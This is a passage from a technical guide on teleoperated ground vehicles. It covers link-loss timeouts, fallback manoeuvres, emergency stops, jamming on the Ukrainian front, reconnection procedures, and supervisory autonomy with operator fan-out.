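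### Choosing the timeout

The stopping-distance formula also gives the distance the vehicle travels after the last heartbeat if the timeout replaces the delay. At 5 m/s, a 0.5 s timeout adds 2.5 m to the braking distance of 4.2 m, for a total of 6.7 m. A 2 s timeout adds 10 m, for a total of 14.2 m.

The vehicle normally keeps executing the last command until the timeout expires, which is riskier in a bend than on a straight. With its wheels turned 10°, the example vehicle changes heading by 17° in 0.5 s and by 67° in 2 s. With a 2 s timeout, it could easily leave the track before the brakes engage.

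The case for a longer timeout is that many dropouts end by themselves. Suppose that in an hour the link drops out 60 times for 0.3 s, 12 times for 1 s and once for 10 s, and that the vehicle stops completely whenever the timeout expires.

| Timeout | Distance travelled | Stops per hour |
|---|---|---|
| 0.2 s | 5.2 m | 73 |
| 0.5 s | 6.7 m | 13 |
| 2 s | 14.2 m | 1 |

If each stop delays the vehicle by 15 s, the 0.2 s timeout loses 18 minutes of every hour and the 0.5 s timeout loses about 3. On this link, lengthening the timeout from 0.2 to 0.5 s is clearly worthwhile, because it eliminates 60 stops an hour and adds 1.5 m of travel. Lengthening it to 2 s eliminates only 12 more stops an hour and adds another 7.5 m.

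These dropouts are invented, and a designer would need a log of real ones from the route. Average delays are a poor substitute because they don't show how often the vehicle loses coverage. A half-second gap is more than ten times the mean round trip in *5G-Enabled Teleoperated Driving*, so ordinary variation would almost never cause one, but a patch without coverage would. *End-to-End Latency Measurement Methodology for Connected and Autonomous Vehicle Teleoperation* cites large-scale measurements of mobile networks in which variable delay remained a key obstacle to remote driving, particularly on the move. A second network could fill some of the gaps. *Feasibility Assessment of Remote Driving via Latency Analysis* recommends combining 5G with short-range vehicle radio. The timer should then run out only when nothing arrives on either.

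Standards leave the timeout value to the designer or the buyer. The Robotic Systems Joint Project Office's *Unmanned Ground Vehicle (UGV) Interoperability Profile (IOP) Overarching Profile* (2011), a set of requirements for US military purchases, requires a drive timeout. JAUS, a family of message standards for unmanned vehicles, includes a command that sets how long a vehicle waits before treating the link as lost. According to OpenJAUS's *SetCommsLostPolicy*, the command accepts only whole seconds. The example vehicle would travel 9.2 m in one second, the shortest nonzero setting, so a vehicle at that speed probably also needs a faster, lower-level watchdog. The JAUS timeout is better suited to deciding when the vehicle should stop waiting for the link to return and, for instance, drive back along its route.

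### Slowing down as the link gets worse

If the vehicle slows down when heartbeats start to go missing, it can wait longer for the next one before stopping. The example vehicle stops within 6.7 m at 5 m/s with a 0.5 s timeout, at 4 m/s with a 1 s timeout, or at 2.7 m/s with a 2 s timeout. On the imaginary link above, driving at 2.7 m/s with the longer timeout would cut the stops from 13 an hour to 1 without adding to the stopping distance. The vehicle would take almost twice as long to cover the same ground, so it should slow down only where the link is bad.

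The speed limit can depend on the share of recent heartbeats that went missing, the round-trip delay or the age of the picture. The limit should fall quickly and rise slowly so that the vehicle doesn't repeatedly speed up and brake at the edge of coverage. JAUS has a similar safeguard for complete losses of contact. A second timer sets how many seconds of contact must pass before the vehicle treats the link as restored.

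Where dropouts are predictable, the route plan can include the limit. *Teleoperation Operational Design Domain based on Minimal Risk Maneuver Capability* (2026) describes how delay, variation in delay and the availability of a connection already influence decisions about where to drive remotely. It connects these factors to the operational design domain, the set of conditions in which a driving system is designed to work. The example vehicle might then be allowed to use a lane with patchy coverage at 2.7 m/s but not at 5 m/s.

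Gradual slowing works only if the link deteriorates gradually. A jammer, or a hill that blocks the signal, can end contact between one heartbeat and the next, so the vehicle still needs a timeout suited to its current speed.

### Planned silence

Sometimes a loss of contact is planned. A vehicle may have to drive through a tunnel, or a unit may switch off its radio so that the enemy can't locate it. If the watchdog treats a planned loss of contact as a failure, a vehicle entering a tunnel stops at the entrance.

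JAUS lets the operator choose beforehand what the vehicle does if it loses contact: stop, continue the mission, go to a given point or retrace the route. A vehicle that can follow a route by itself could be set to continue in a tunnel, where loss of contact is expected, and to stop everywhere else. The danger is that the operator forgets to change the setting back, and the vehicle keeps going after an accidental loss an hour later. Limiting the "continue" setting to a stretch of road and a period of time would prevent that. If the tunnel should take 40 s, for example, the vehicle could treat silence beyond 60 s as an unplanned loss of contact.

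The operator also needs to see which setting is in force. The JAUS status message described in OpenJAUS's *ReportCommsLostStatus* has three values: disabled when there is no policy, enabled when a policy is set but not running, and active when the vehicle is carrying it out. The active value is the least useful to a remote operator because the message usually can't arrive until contact returns.

### Emergency-stop links

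An emergency stop, or e-stop, is a separate way for a person to halt the vehicle. If it used the same radio and software as the driving commands, it could fail along with them.

The *Transponder and Emergency Stop Integration Guide* (2019) from DARPA, a US military research agency, describes an emergency-stop system for the Subterranean Challenge, the agency's contest for robots that explore underground. Every mobile robot over 0.5 kg had to carry a 9 g receiver that operated at 902–928 MHz, independently of the team's own radios. When a stop signal arrived, one pin on the receiver switched from low to high voltage and stayed there, and the robot had to halt safely within 30 s. Each team had its own encryption key so that a stray signal could not stop its robots. Teams also had to provide their own wireless emergency stop and a physical one on the robot.

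Thirty seconds is far too long to prevent a collision, since the example vehicle could travel more than 140 m in that time and still comply. The receiver was meant to make the course safe for staff collecting robots after a run. That also helps explain why a lack of signal did not trigger it, as robots deep underground would often have been out of range. The drawback is that a broken receiver looks the same as one that has received no stop signal. Restarting the receiver also clears the stop, so a brief power failure on the robot could cancel a stop already in effect.

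Other e-stops stop the vehicle when their signal is lost. Avular's *emergency stops*, a manual for a ground robot, specifies that the robot will not drive unless it is in contact with its e-stop transmitter. The robot therefore stops if the transmitter breaks or its battery runs flat, but it also stops when it leaves the transmitter's range, which is about 100 m in the open and much less with obstacles in the way. A supply cart several kilometres from its operator would need a much stronger e-stop radio, and every dropout would cause a needless stop.

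A separate radio is of limited use if its signal then passes through the computer that has failed. The wheelchair's e-stop button bypasses the main computer but still relies on the microcontroller. *ZeloS* has a certified wireless e-stop and a switch on the vehicle, and either one cuts torque to the motors through a second, independent safety system. *System and Method for Processing Safety Signals in an Autonomous Vehicle* (Barrett, Allard and colleagues, 2009) describes three parallel paths for a stop signal: a hard-wired circuit, a dedicated network of microprocessors, and software on the main computer. All of these designs also need a brake that works without the computer, because the vehicle would roll if its motors were cut on a slope.

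## What the vehicle does when no operator is in control

Once the timeout expires, the vehicle can do only what its sensors and software allow. Almost any vehicle can brake, but driving back along the route requires a record of that route and a way to detect obstacles, and continuing the mission requires a complete self-driving system. Each of these options, including stopping, is dangerous in some places.

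| Fallback action | Sensing it needs | Where it does harm |
|---|---|---|
| Brake hard | None | In traffic, with another vehicle close behind |
| Brake gently | None to brake, but forward sensing to know that there is room | In a bend, or with something just ahead |
| Stop in a safer place | Edges of the lane or track, free space beside it, traffic alongside and behind | Where the verge is soft or a cyclist is already there |
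| Stay stopped and wait | A check that the vehicle is not rolling | On a level crossing, in a radio dead zone or under fire |
| Retrace the path to the last good signal | A record of the route, the vehicle's position and obstacles behind it | Where something now blocks the path |
| Drive to a preset point | Position, a map and obstacles on the way | Where the route or the point itself has become unsafe |
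| Continue the mission | Everything needed for driving without help | Where conditions have changed since the operator approved the trip |

A vehicle can also try several of these actions in turn, for instance braking gently, waiting 30 s and then driving back toward the last place with a good signal.

### Braking in traffic

A road vehicle without self-driving software can't keep going after link loss, because nobody is steering and it will soon leave its lane even if its wheels are straight. Braking to a standstill is the obvious response, but it can cause a collision from behind, since the following driver sees no red light or pedestrian and can react only to the brake lights.

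In *Safety Blind Spot in Remote Driving*, Brettin, Braun and colleagues (2025) simulated a remotely driven vehicle that loses its link and immediately brakes at 3.41 m/s², a rate between everyday and emergency braking, while another vehicle is following it. They took drone recordings of a straight urban road with a 50 km/h limit and selected pairs in which a car or van was clearly following another vehicle. Each video frame of each pair became the start of a simulation, for a total of about 186,000 scenes.

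The simulated driver of the rear vehicle did nothing for a set reaction time and then followed one of two models. In the sudden braking model, the driver brakes at a constant 3.41 m/s². In the intelligent driver model, which researchers mostly use to study traffic flow, the driver continuously responds to the gap and the difference in speed, braking at up to 3.41 m/s². Brettin and colleagues then repeated the simulation with the front vehicle braking half as hard. The table gives the share of scenes that ended in a rear-end collision.

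| Following driver's reaction time | Front vehicle brakes at 3.41 m/s²: sudden braking / intelligent driver | Front vehicle brakes at 1.71 m/s²: sudden braking / intelligent driver |
|---|---|---|
| 0.5 s | 0.9% / 0.9% | 0.01% / 0.01% |
| 1.0 s | 8% / 9% | 1% / 1% |
| 1.5 s | 27% / 47% | 6% / 7% |
| 2.0 s | 49% / 73% | 19% / 35% |
| 2.5 s | 65% / 86% | 37% / 83% |

A reaction time of 2 s is a fairly cautious assumption. An earlier study of rear-end crashes used it for the great majority of drivers, and US road designers allow 2.5 s. Many drivers would react faster, so the rows for 1 and 1.5 s matter too.

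Simple arithmetic explains most of the pattern. If two cars travel at the same speed and brake equally hard, the one behind avoids a collision only if the gap is at least its speed multiplied by the driver's reaction time. At 50 km/h and 2 s, that is 28 m. If the gap is only 15 m, the rear car hits the front one while going about 25 km/h faster. If the front car brakes half as hard, the following driver has time to match its speed by braking harder than it does, and the gap shrinks by at most 7 m.

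Harder braking by the following driver doesn't reduce collisions if the front vehicle also brakes harder. When Brettin and colleagues raised both vehicles' deceleration to 6.5 m/s², with a reaction time of 1 s and the intelligent driver model, 10% of scenes ended in a collision, slightly more than at the lower deceleration.

These percentages are shares of start scenes, not crash rates. A pair filmed for ten seconds at 25 frames a second would supply 250 nearly identical scenes, so one tailgater can count many times. Brettin and colleagues didn't estimate how often a remotely driven car loses its link or how often another car is close behind it. If a vehicle lost its link once in 100 hours of driving, had a follower like those in the recordings 30% of the time, and was hit in 49% of the link losses with such a follower, it would have one such crash in about 680 hours. If it lost its link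 once in 10,000 hours, it would have one in about 68,000 hours.

The results for slow drivers also depend heavily on the model. At 2.5 s, halving the braking cuts collisions from 65% to 37% in one model but only from 86% to 83% in the other. The intelligent driver model was not built for rear-end collisions, as Brettin and colleagues acknowledge, and its driver often starts braking too gently. The simulation covers only one stretch of road and leaves out automatic emergency braking in the following car, which could prevent or soften many of the collisions. It is good evidence that hard braking after link loss is a hazard in town, but it is a poor guide to how often people would get hurt.

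If a remotely driven car brakes hard and is hit from behind, the harm could be serious. Brettin and colleagues give the example of a heavy truck following the car. Even if the car is empty, the impact can injure the truck driver or push the car onto a pavement. If the truck stops in time, the vehicle behind it may not. Human drivers rarely brake this hard for no visible reason, so most of these crashes would add to those that already happen.

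### Braking gently and keeping the path clear

Gentler braking makes the vehicle less likely to be hit from behind but more likely to hit something ahead. At 50 km/h, halving the deceleration of 3.41 m/s² doubles the braking distance from 28 to 57 m. Brettin and colleagues simulated only the traffic behind, so their results make gentle braking look safer than a full comparison would.

In a bend, the extra distance also takes the vehicle further off course if its steering stays fixed. With its wheels turned 10°, the example vehicle changes heading by 28° while braking to a stop from 5 m/s at its usual 3 m/s². If it brakes half as hard, it changes heading by 56°, which could easily put it in a ditch on a narrow track.

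A vehicle that can measure the clear distance ahead doesn't need a fixed rate. It can brake just hard enough to stop within that distance:

deceleration = speed² / (2 × clear distance)

At 50 km/h, a vehicle with 57 m of clear road can stop by braking gently at 1.7 m/s², but with 35 m it must brake at about 2.8 m/s². If a rear sensor detects no following traffic, the vehicle can brake hard.

Engineers at the Technical University of Munich proposed the free corridor method, in which the operator's screen shows the path the vehicle would follow if the link failed at that moment. The operator drives so that this path stays clear. If the link fails, the vehicle steers along the path and stops before its end, so it still needs enough steering control of its own to stay in the corridor.

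With a 0.5 s timeout, the example vehicle needs a corridor of 6.7 m at full speed, or 10.8 m if it brakes half as hard. If the operator approaches a parked truck and can't steer around it, the corridor has to shrink with the distance to the truck. At 5 m from the truck, the vehicle may go no faster than 4.2 m/s, even with its normal braking.

How long the corridor should be is an open question. A long corridor may force the operator to drive unreasonably slowly, and it may be impossible to keep all of it clear on a winding street or past roadworks. If the corridor is short, the vehicle has to brake almost as hard as it can, which again risks a collision from behind. A corridor that was clear when the operator last saw it can also become blocked after the link fails, for example if a child runs out from behind a parked van.

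Brettin and colleagues reject the driver-assistance systems already in many cars as a fallback for link loss. Automatic emergency braking reduces the harm in an imminent collision but does not drive the car. Lane keeping and adaptive cruise control do some of the driving, but they need a driver to watch and correct them, and after link loss there isn't one. These systems could still make a stop less dangerous in some cases, but a designer couldn't count on them to make it safe.

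### Driving remotely only where the vehicle can stop safely by itself

*Teleoperation Operational Design Domain based on Minimal Risk Maneuver Capability* goes further than the free corridor by proposing that people should drive a vehicle remotely only where it can perform a minimal risk manoeuvre unaided. Such a manoeuvre is meant to bring the vehicle to a stable stopped condition with as little risk as possible. The proposal excludes braking blindly in a straight line, which may happen to end in that condition, because the vehicle has not taken its surroundings into account.

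The proposal's main example is a self-driving car whose software cannot handle construction sites. When the car reaches one, it calls a remote operator, who guides it through and then hands control back. This is a common argument for remote driving, and it holds as long as the communication link works.

If the link fails while an operator is driving a car through a work site, the car's own software has to take over. It might hit a worker, or brake as hard as possible in front of a truck. The car needed the operator because its software could not deal with the site reliably, so its designers have no good reason to trust the software with an emergency there. The same problem arises if the operator takes over on a clear road and heavy rain begins before the link fails.

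The remedy for link loss is a separate system whose only task is to bring the car to a safe stop. Before the car enters a site that its own software cannot handle, the software checks whether this system can work there. If it can, the operator may drive through. Otherwise the car has to stop before the site. An operator could physically drive on, but the car would then have no dependable response to link loss.

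Stopping safely in a work zone is easier than finding a way through it. The system must detect workers and avoid halting in the path of a digger, but it doesn't have to understand a hand signal or choose between two rows of cones. Low speed also makes stopping much easier. At 2 m/s, with a 0.5 s timeout and gentle braking at 1.5 m/s², the example vehicle stops in about 2.3 m. A driver following at the same speed with a 2 s reaction time would need a gap of only about 4 m if both vehicles braked equally hard.

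An authority could use the same principle to decide when a route is open. In another of the proposal's examples, a car's self-driving software can handle a motorway in dry weather, and its emergency system also works in rain, but neither works in snow. The authority might then allow the car on that motorway in summer, with an operator driving it when it rains, and ban it in winter.

Under this rule, safety no longer depends on a perfect link, which nobody can guarantee. The link only has to be good enough to make remote driving practical. The drawback is that remote driving loses much of its appeal as a way to go where self-driving software can't. According to the proposal, a system that reaches a safe stop with no human backup is itself a highly automated driving system. The places where operators are most useful tend to be the hardest for such a system. The proposal has not been tested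 in a trial, so it remains unclear how much of the road network the system could cover.

The proposal leaves room for exceptions in emergencies, natural disasters and war zones, where driving without a safe fallback may prevent greater harm. Supply runs in Ukraine would be a war-zone case.

### Slopes, mud and blocked paths

Off the road, the terrain can make a simple stop fail. The US Department of Defense's *Unmanned System Safety Engineering Precepts Guide for DoD Acquisition* (2021) recommends in precept PSP-8 that a vehicle that loses its link enter a predetermined state of safe or acceptable risk while it tries to restore contact. One of the failures it lists is a UGV that keeps rolling down a slope after link loss and hits people or other vehicles.

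On a 10° slope, gravity accelerates the example vehicle downhill at 1.7 m/s². The remotely driven wheelchair described earlier spends a second in neutral before its brake engages, which could add almost 1.7 m/s to its speed on this slope. With its brakes on, the example vehicle needs about 10 m to stop from 5 m/s, compared with 4.2 m on level ground. In mud that halves its braking to 1.5 m/s², it can't stop until the slope eases.

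No fallback action can fix that last case once the link is lost. The operator or the software has to keep the speed down before the vehicle starts the descent, or choose another route. The construction-site rule also applies here, and the vehicle needs only a tilt sensor and a rough estimate of grip to follow it.

Under Precept DSP-7, an unexpected loss of communications should also put the vehicle in a safe state after a set time, and the control station should notify the operator immediately. The safe state can depend on the surroundings. Under Precept DSP-11, designers should work out these states beforehand, taking into account the mission, the vehicle's location and any damage. The precept's example is an unmanned boat whose steering cable snapped. The boat entered its preset safe state, which made it circle until it ran out of fuel. A remote shut-off switch would have been better.

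DSP-11 also describes a UGV that lost its command signal and drove itself to a preset exit point at reduced speed. It had a system for avoiding obstacles behind it. At low speed, the vehicle only needs to detect obstacles a short distance away. With a 0.1 s delay, the example vehicle stops in less than 30 cm at 1 m/s, so a cheap rear sensor with a range of a metre or two would be enough. At 5 m/s, it would need 4.7 m to stop. However, a 200 m retreat at 1 m/s takes more than three minutes.

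Retracing the path to the last good signal looks safer than driving to a preset point because the vehicle has just crossed the same ground. The vehicle still needs to detect obstacles on the way back, since the path may have changed. Another vehicle may have stopped on it, or a shell may have left a crater. The vehicle's own wheels can also churn up soft ground so badly that it gets stuck on the second pass. If the vehicle finds the path blocked, it needs a fallback, which is usually to stop.

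Position errors also limit retracing. If the vehicle has no satellite positioning and its position estimate drifts by 2% of the distance travelled, the error after 60 m is 1.2 m, which may be acceptable on a wide track. After 1 km it is 20 m, enough to put the vehicle in the wrong field unless it can recognise landmarks. Retracing is therefore best suited to short distances, such as backing out from behind a hill.

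Whether to wait or move depends mostly on why the link failed. If the network is briefly overloaded, the link will probably recover while the vehicle stands still. If a hill is blocking the signal, waiting may never restore it. The vehicle's computer can't always distinguish the two, but a record of signal strength helps. A signal that faded steadily over the last 30 m suggests that the vehicle's location caused the failure, and going back is likely to restore the link.

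### When a stopped vehicle can be captured or destroyed

A stationary vehicle is usually less dangerous on a public road than one moving without supervision, but near a front line, stopping gives an enemy time to destroy the vehicle or tow it away. The US Department of Defense notes that an unmanned vehicle's value includes its sensitive information and its usefulness to whoever captures it. It also recommends letting operators set alternative recovery points before or during a mission, partly to prevent the enemy from capturing equipment. The choice of point should account for the remaining fuel or battery charge.

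A commander could roughly compare the risks of retreating and waiting. Suppose that driving back 40 m unaided has a 5% chance of losing the vehicle to a ditch or another obstacle, and that each minute in view of enemy drones has a 2% chance of losing it to an attack. Retreating is then as risky as waiting about two and a half minutes. The vehicle should wait before moving if most dropouts on that route end within 30 s, but leave at once if they usually last ten minutes. The attack risk is harder to estimate, and it can change within an hour.

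The guide recommends putting the safety of personnel ahead of saving an unmanned system, so it is better to lose a cart than to run over a soldier. A vehicle therefore needs much better sensing to retreat through a trench line full of friendly troops than to cross an empty field. Without that sensing, it should probably stop, even if that leaves it open to attack.

The recovery point can become dangerous too. People may be working there, and several carts hit by the same jamming may arrive together. A cart that always returns to its unit can also lead an enemy drone to the unit. An opponent can exploit any fixed response. If carts always turn back when they lose contact, for example, a jammer can stop every delivery without destroying any vehicles. This would be harder if the response varied by location, such as a cart turning back in the first half of its route but continuing in the second.

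### Practice under jamming in Ukraine

Most of the effort in Ukraine seems to go into maintaining the link to the operator, because most ground robots depend on it. RAND's *Robots Just Captured a Russian Position in Ukraine* (2026) describes ground robots as still mostly remotely operated, with growing autonomy that so far tends to cover specific tasks. Defense One's *Russians will surrender to robots. Russian robots won’t* (2026) identifies communications and navigation as obstacles to robotic ground assault.

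Serhii Beskrestnov, an adviser to Ukraine's defence minister, considers stable communications the critical limit on what ground robots can do. *Problem with Ukraine’s 25,000 combat robots isn’t hardware*, the Euromaidan Press article that reports his view, adds that a robot does not pause gracefully when it briefly loses its connection.

One approach is to give the vehicle many links to its operator. CEPA's *Mechanical Medics Transform Ukraine's Frontline* describes a unit that uses the Starlink satellite service, Wi-Fi bridges, fibre-optic lines and mesh networks, in which radios relay messages to one another. The unit's delivery robot has 16 connection points and switches automatically to the best one. Starlink needs satellite positioning to find its satellites, so heavy jamming of positioning signals can cut that link as well. The same jamming may also disable a fallback that uses satellite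 positioning to drive the robot to a preset point.

A fibre-optic cable is immune to jamming but can snag or break. In April 2025 the Ukrainian defence-technology agency Brave1 tested seven UGV models with fibre-optic control. According to Euromaidan Press' *TWZ* (2025), the vehicles withstood the jamming but stalled when their cables caught on debris and vegetation. RAND notes that blasts, shrapnel and rough ground can also sever a cable.

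If the control cable is cut, neither waiting nor returning to the last place with a good signal will restore the link, since the signal loss didn't depend on where the vehicle was. The vehicle needs a second link by radio, or enough autonomy to get home. Reversing along its path also risks winding the loose cable around its wheels.

Zvezda's *Операторов наземных роботов под Владимиром научили работать в условиях РЭБ* (2026), a report by a Russian military television channel, covers a course that trains ground robot operators to work under jamming, including when they lose video. An operator explains that if the robot's video fails partly or completely, the crew can follow its movement through a small drone's camera. This keeps a person in control only while driving commands still reach the robot, so the robot still needs a fallback for when they don't. The drone also needs its own working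 link.

Some Ukrainian developers are giving robots enough autonomy to cross a gap in coverage. TechUkraine's *Lanka Robotics* describes a start-up's camera-based module that lets a UGV drive 100 m without a link or satellite positioning. The vehicle can stay on course or return to the last point with a stable connection. The company developed the module partly because Starlink drops out along tree lines and between tall buildings, and it reports that a delay of 1 to 2 s can lead to the loss of a vehicle. These figures come from the developer and don't measure how often the module succeeds.

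A limit of 100 m would let the example vehicle drive at full speed for 20 s without contact. If the limit applies to the total distance driven, the vehicle has to turn round after 50 m at the latest to be able to return. Staying on course is better for a known gap of 80 m, and turning back is better for a gap of unknown length.

Robots can now make longer drives unaided on prepared routes. In *Ukrainian troops scan the route with a laser, build a 3D map*, Mukhina (2026) reported that a Ukrainian National Guard unit's robot covered almost 20 km with no one steering. It followed a route that the troops had scanned in 3D beforehand, which left the crew free to watch for mines and Russian drones. In *AI drives Ukrainian ground robots on 17-hour front-line route*, Katola (2026) reported a longer operation, which the robots' maker described as the first of its kind.

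These drives make "continue the mission" a realistic fallback for supply runs. A robot that can follow 20 km of scanned track without its crew steering can presumably follow the next 500 m after its link fails. But once the link failed, the crew in Mukhina's report could not warn the robot about a new mine on the track or a drone overhead, and a scan made the day before would show neither. Continuing is most attractive when the robot is close to its destination, because turning back would expose it for longer.

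### When the link returns

Reconnecting can itself be dangerous because old commands may then reach the vehicle. If the station sends ten driving commands a second and a relay stores them during a 30 s outage, the relay will hold 300 when contact returns.

The age check described earlier would reject stale commands, but it is better not to store them. DSP-11 recommends limiting how many undelivered messages count as valid and for how long. With a limit of 0.5 s, the relay in the example would hold at most five commands. DSP-7 suggests considering a time of validity for every command that affects safety. One limit won't suit every command, because a steering command is useless after half a second, while an order to return to base may still be right ten minutes later.

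The operator then needs to find out what the vehicle is doing. The US guide recommends treating an unmanned system as unsafe until someone has verified that it is in a safe state, including when it has been out of sight or contact. The operator should also confirm that this state is the intended one before starting any task. The last picture before the outage is a poor basis for these checks. If the example vehicle has turned round and driven 40 m back, pushing the stick forward will drive it toward home, away from its destination.

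Before driving off, the operator should have a fresh picture and know the vehicle's position, direction, speed and battery charge. The station should also show which fallback action is running and whether the vehicle is damaged. To help with recovery, the guide advises recording the vehicle's last known state and configuration on both the vehicle and the station. If the vehicle's computer has restarted, the restart must not make anything move.

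Someone else may also have tried to take control during the outage. The guide lists rechecking the controller's identity among its protections against abnormal control. The check takes a little time, but the delay is worthwhile when the enemy who jammed the link may also be trying to impersonate the operator.

Several people may have a legitimate claim to the vehicle. A second operator may be closer and have a better signal, while the first still expects to continue. If both send commands, the vehicle might receive "left" from one and "right" from the other. According to the guide, a vehicle should accept commands from only one authorised controller at a time. In a normal transfer, the first operator keeps control until the second confirms having all the necessary data, then tells the second to take over.

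Link loss can interrupt this procedure halfway, or an attack can destroy the first operator's station. According to the guide, a normal transfer may then be impossible, and another operator may have to take control. Under the guide, a human commander can also withdraw one controller's authority and grant it to another. A sensible design would have the vehicle store the identity of its last authorised controller and reject commands from anyone else until the commander names a replacement. The replacement needs credentials that the vehicle can check without contacting the lost station, so the unit has to set them up before the mission.

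The fallback should remain in force until one operator has explicitly taken over. If it ended when the first message got through, a cart backing away from a ditch might stop responding to its own software before anyone had looked at the camera image. As after an automatic stop, the operator should have to centre the stick and then press a button to resume control. Until then, the vehicle stays safe even if the link drops again.

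## Autonomy that runs unless the operator intervenes

A vehicle that can drive itself back to where it last had a good signal can also drive itself while the link is working. Under management by exception, it drives itself for the whole trip, and the operator intervenes only to change something.

In a short, repeating cycle, the vehicle's software plans a path, shows it on the operator's screen, follows it and compares the result with new sensor readings. Small decisions, such as steering round a stone, may come up several times a second, and larger ones, such as which fork to take, every few minutes. The cycle continues until the vehicle arrives, the operator intervenes, or the software encounters a situation it can't handle and requests help.

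### Acting at once or after a veto period

The vehicle has to make small decisions immediately. If the example vehicle swerves at full speed toward a ditch 5 m away, the operator's stop command will arrive too late, so the vehicle's own safety checks have to catch the mistake.

For larger decisions, the vehicle can announce its plan, wait for a set time, and then go ahead unless the operator cancels it. Latency uses up part of this veto period, because the announcement has to reach the operator and the veto has to get back. If the veto period is five seconds, the operator of the example vehicle has 4.7 s to notice the plan, understand it and decide. A round-trip delay of 2 s would leave only 3 s.

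The vehicle can keep moving during the veto period if it announces its plan for each stretch while driving the one before. At 5 m/s, a ten-second period means announcing a turn at least 50 m in advance. That is easy for a mapped fork, but onboard sensors have trouble detecting a ditch even from 10 m. Veto periods therefore suit decisions based on a map much better than decisions based on what the sensors have just detected.

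The operator may also stay silent because the announcement never arrived. To rule this out, the control station can send a confirmation once the plan is on the screen, and the vehicle can wait for it before starting the countdown. However, the confirmation doesn't show that anyone has read the plan.

### Stopping, rerouting and taking the controls

The simplest intervention is to stop the vehicle. An operator who suspects the current plan is wrong can do this without having a better one, and the command is short enough to get through on a poor link. The vehicle then stands still until someone decides what it should do next.

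Correcting the route takes more thought but leaves the driving to the vehicle. In Crandall and Goodrich's *Experiments in Adjustable Autonomy*, the operator places icons on a map. A goal icon marks the destination, an arrow shows which way to go at a given spot, and a rejection icon marks a place to avoid. The software combines the icons into one preferred direction, then adjusts it using sonar readings to avoid obstacles. Delay matters little here because an icon that arrives two seconds late still marks the right place.

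Taking the controls gives the operator the most influence, but it also brings back all the problems of driving through a delayed picture. The vehicle's protection can stay on, though. In Crandall and Goodrich's system, when the operator picks up the joystick, it replaces the icons as the source of the preferred direction, and the same obstacle avoidance keeps running.

The designer also has to decide what happens after the operator lets go. *Systems and methods for control of an unmanned ground vehicle*, a patent for vehicles that people can also drive by hand, describes motors that move the vehicle's own throttle, brake and steering levers through linkages. If a person moves a lever, the linkage separates, and a sensor detects this and interrupts autonomous driving. When the linkage reconnects, a policy set for that control determines whether autonomous driving resumes at once, resumes after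 a delay or remains off. A related patent of the same title makes broader claims that don't require the separation to be mechanical. On a remotely supervised vehicle, moving the joystick off centre could trigger the same interruption.

Each policy has a drawback. Suppose the operator steers the example vehicle around a flooded hole that its software classified as flat ground. If autonomy resumes at once with the old plan, the vehicle may turn back toward the hole. A delay gives the operator time to mark the hole on the map. If autonomy stays off until the operator restarts it, the vehicle can't return to the hole by itself, but it will sit idle if the operator forgets to restart it. A designer could reasonably let autonomy resume automatically after a small speed correction and require a restart after someone brakes hard.

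### Less attention and more tolerance of delay

An operator who drives a robot directly can't look away for more than a moment. Crandall and Goodrich illustrate the effect of autonomy with a graph of a robot's effectiveness against the time since its operator last attended to it. A directly driven robot can be very effective, but its curve drops almost vertically once the operator turns away. A fully autonomous robot's curve is lower but flat. The curve for a robot that follows a series of waypoints set by the operator falls between the two.

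They also point out that when an operator turns from one robot to another, the first experits a voluntary time delay. Methods developed for slow links therefore also help with divided attention, and vice versa. If the example vehicle needs a new instruction every 90 s, an extra two seconds of latency lengthens each cycle by about 2%, but the same delay would make direct driving at full speed nearly impossible.

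The time the operator saves can go to watching for threats, examining what the vehicle has found, or supervising more vehicles. Olsen and Goodrich, in *Metrics for Evaluating Human-Robot Interactions*, give a way to estimate how many vehicles one person could handle. Neglect time is how long a robot stays acceptably effective without attention. Interaction time is how long the operator then needs to get it going again. Olsen and Goodrich call this quantity interaction effort, because much of it is thinking, which is hard to time. The share of the operator's attention that one robot takes up is

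attention demand = interaction time / (interaction time + neglect time)

and fan-out, the number of robots that one person can operate, is the inverse:

fan-out = neglect time / interaction time + 1

If a vehicle can drive unattended for 90 s (its neglect time) between interactions that take 15 s each, the operator can attend to six others in that time, for a fan-out of seven vehicles. In direct teleoperation, neglect time is close to zero, so the fan-out is 1.

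A higher fan-out isn't always an improvement. Olsen and Goodrich note that slowing a robot down lengthens its neglect time, because it takes longer to reach the next point where it needs help. Suppose the example vehicle needs help every 450 m and stands still while the operator helps it. At 5 m/s, its neglect time is 90 s. At half that speed, its neglect time is 180 s and the fan-out rises from 7 to 13. But every 15 s of the operator's attention still yields 450 m of driving, so the larger fleet covers no more ground. Halving the interaction time to 7.5 s at 5 m/s also raises the fan-out to 13, but it doubles the distance the fleet covers.

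Neglect time also depends on how the experimenter measures it. The experimenter can give the robot a random goal and time how long it makes progress, or record how long real users leave it alone. Olsen and Goodrich found that the two measurements can differ, because users often notice a robot heading into a dead end before the robot detects a problem, and users who distrust the robot step in sooner.

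### Why the real number is lower

The formula's figure of seven vehicles holds only if each vehicle requests help after the operator has finished with the previous one, but real vehicles request help at irregular times. If the operator spends 15 s with one vehicle while six others are driving, there is about a 63% chance that at least one of the six will request help in that time.

The table shows the effect on the whole fleet, calculated with a standard queueing model. The model assumes that both times vary randomly around their averages of 90 s and 15 s, and that each vehicle stands still from when it requests help until the operator finishes with it.

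| Vehicles | Average number driving | Average number waiting | Average wait before help begins |
|---|---|---|---|
| 3 | 2.5 | 0.1 | 5 s |
| 5 | 3.8 | 0.5 | 12 s |
| 7 | 4.9 | 1.3 | 24 s |
| 10 | 5.7 | 3.3 | 52 s |

With seven vehicles, an average of 4.9 are driving, fewer than the six that the formula implies. Adding three more vehicles raises that average by less than one and more than doubles the wait. A vehicle standing still for a minute does little harm on a quiet farm, but near a front line an operator might be better off with three vehicles that rarely wait.

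Requests also tend to arrive close together, which the calculation leaves out. If rain turns a shared track to mud, all seven vehicles may stop at nearly the same time, and the last will wait 90 s for its turn.

Interactions can also take longer as the fleet grows. Olsen and Goodrich cite the limits of memory, because the operator has to keep track of each robot's situation and abilities. After several minutes away from a vehicle, the operator has to work out where it was going and why it stopped. If that lengthens the interaction from 15 to 30 s, the fan-out falls from 7 to 4.

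False alarms have a similar effect. Wijesoma, Acosta Calderon and colleagues (2010), in *On the Redefinition of Fan Out Metric for Human Robot Interactions*, point out that the usual measure of fan-out does not account for them. If a vehicle stops for tall grass as often as it stops for a real problem, it needs attention every 45 s on average, and the fan-out is again 4. The task can also limit fan-out, since ten carts on a single narrow track will mostly get in one another's way.

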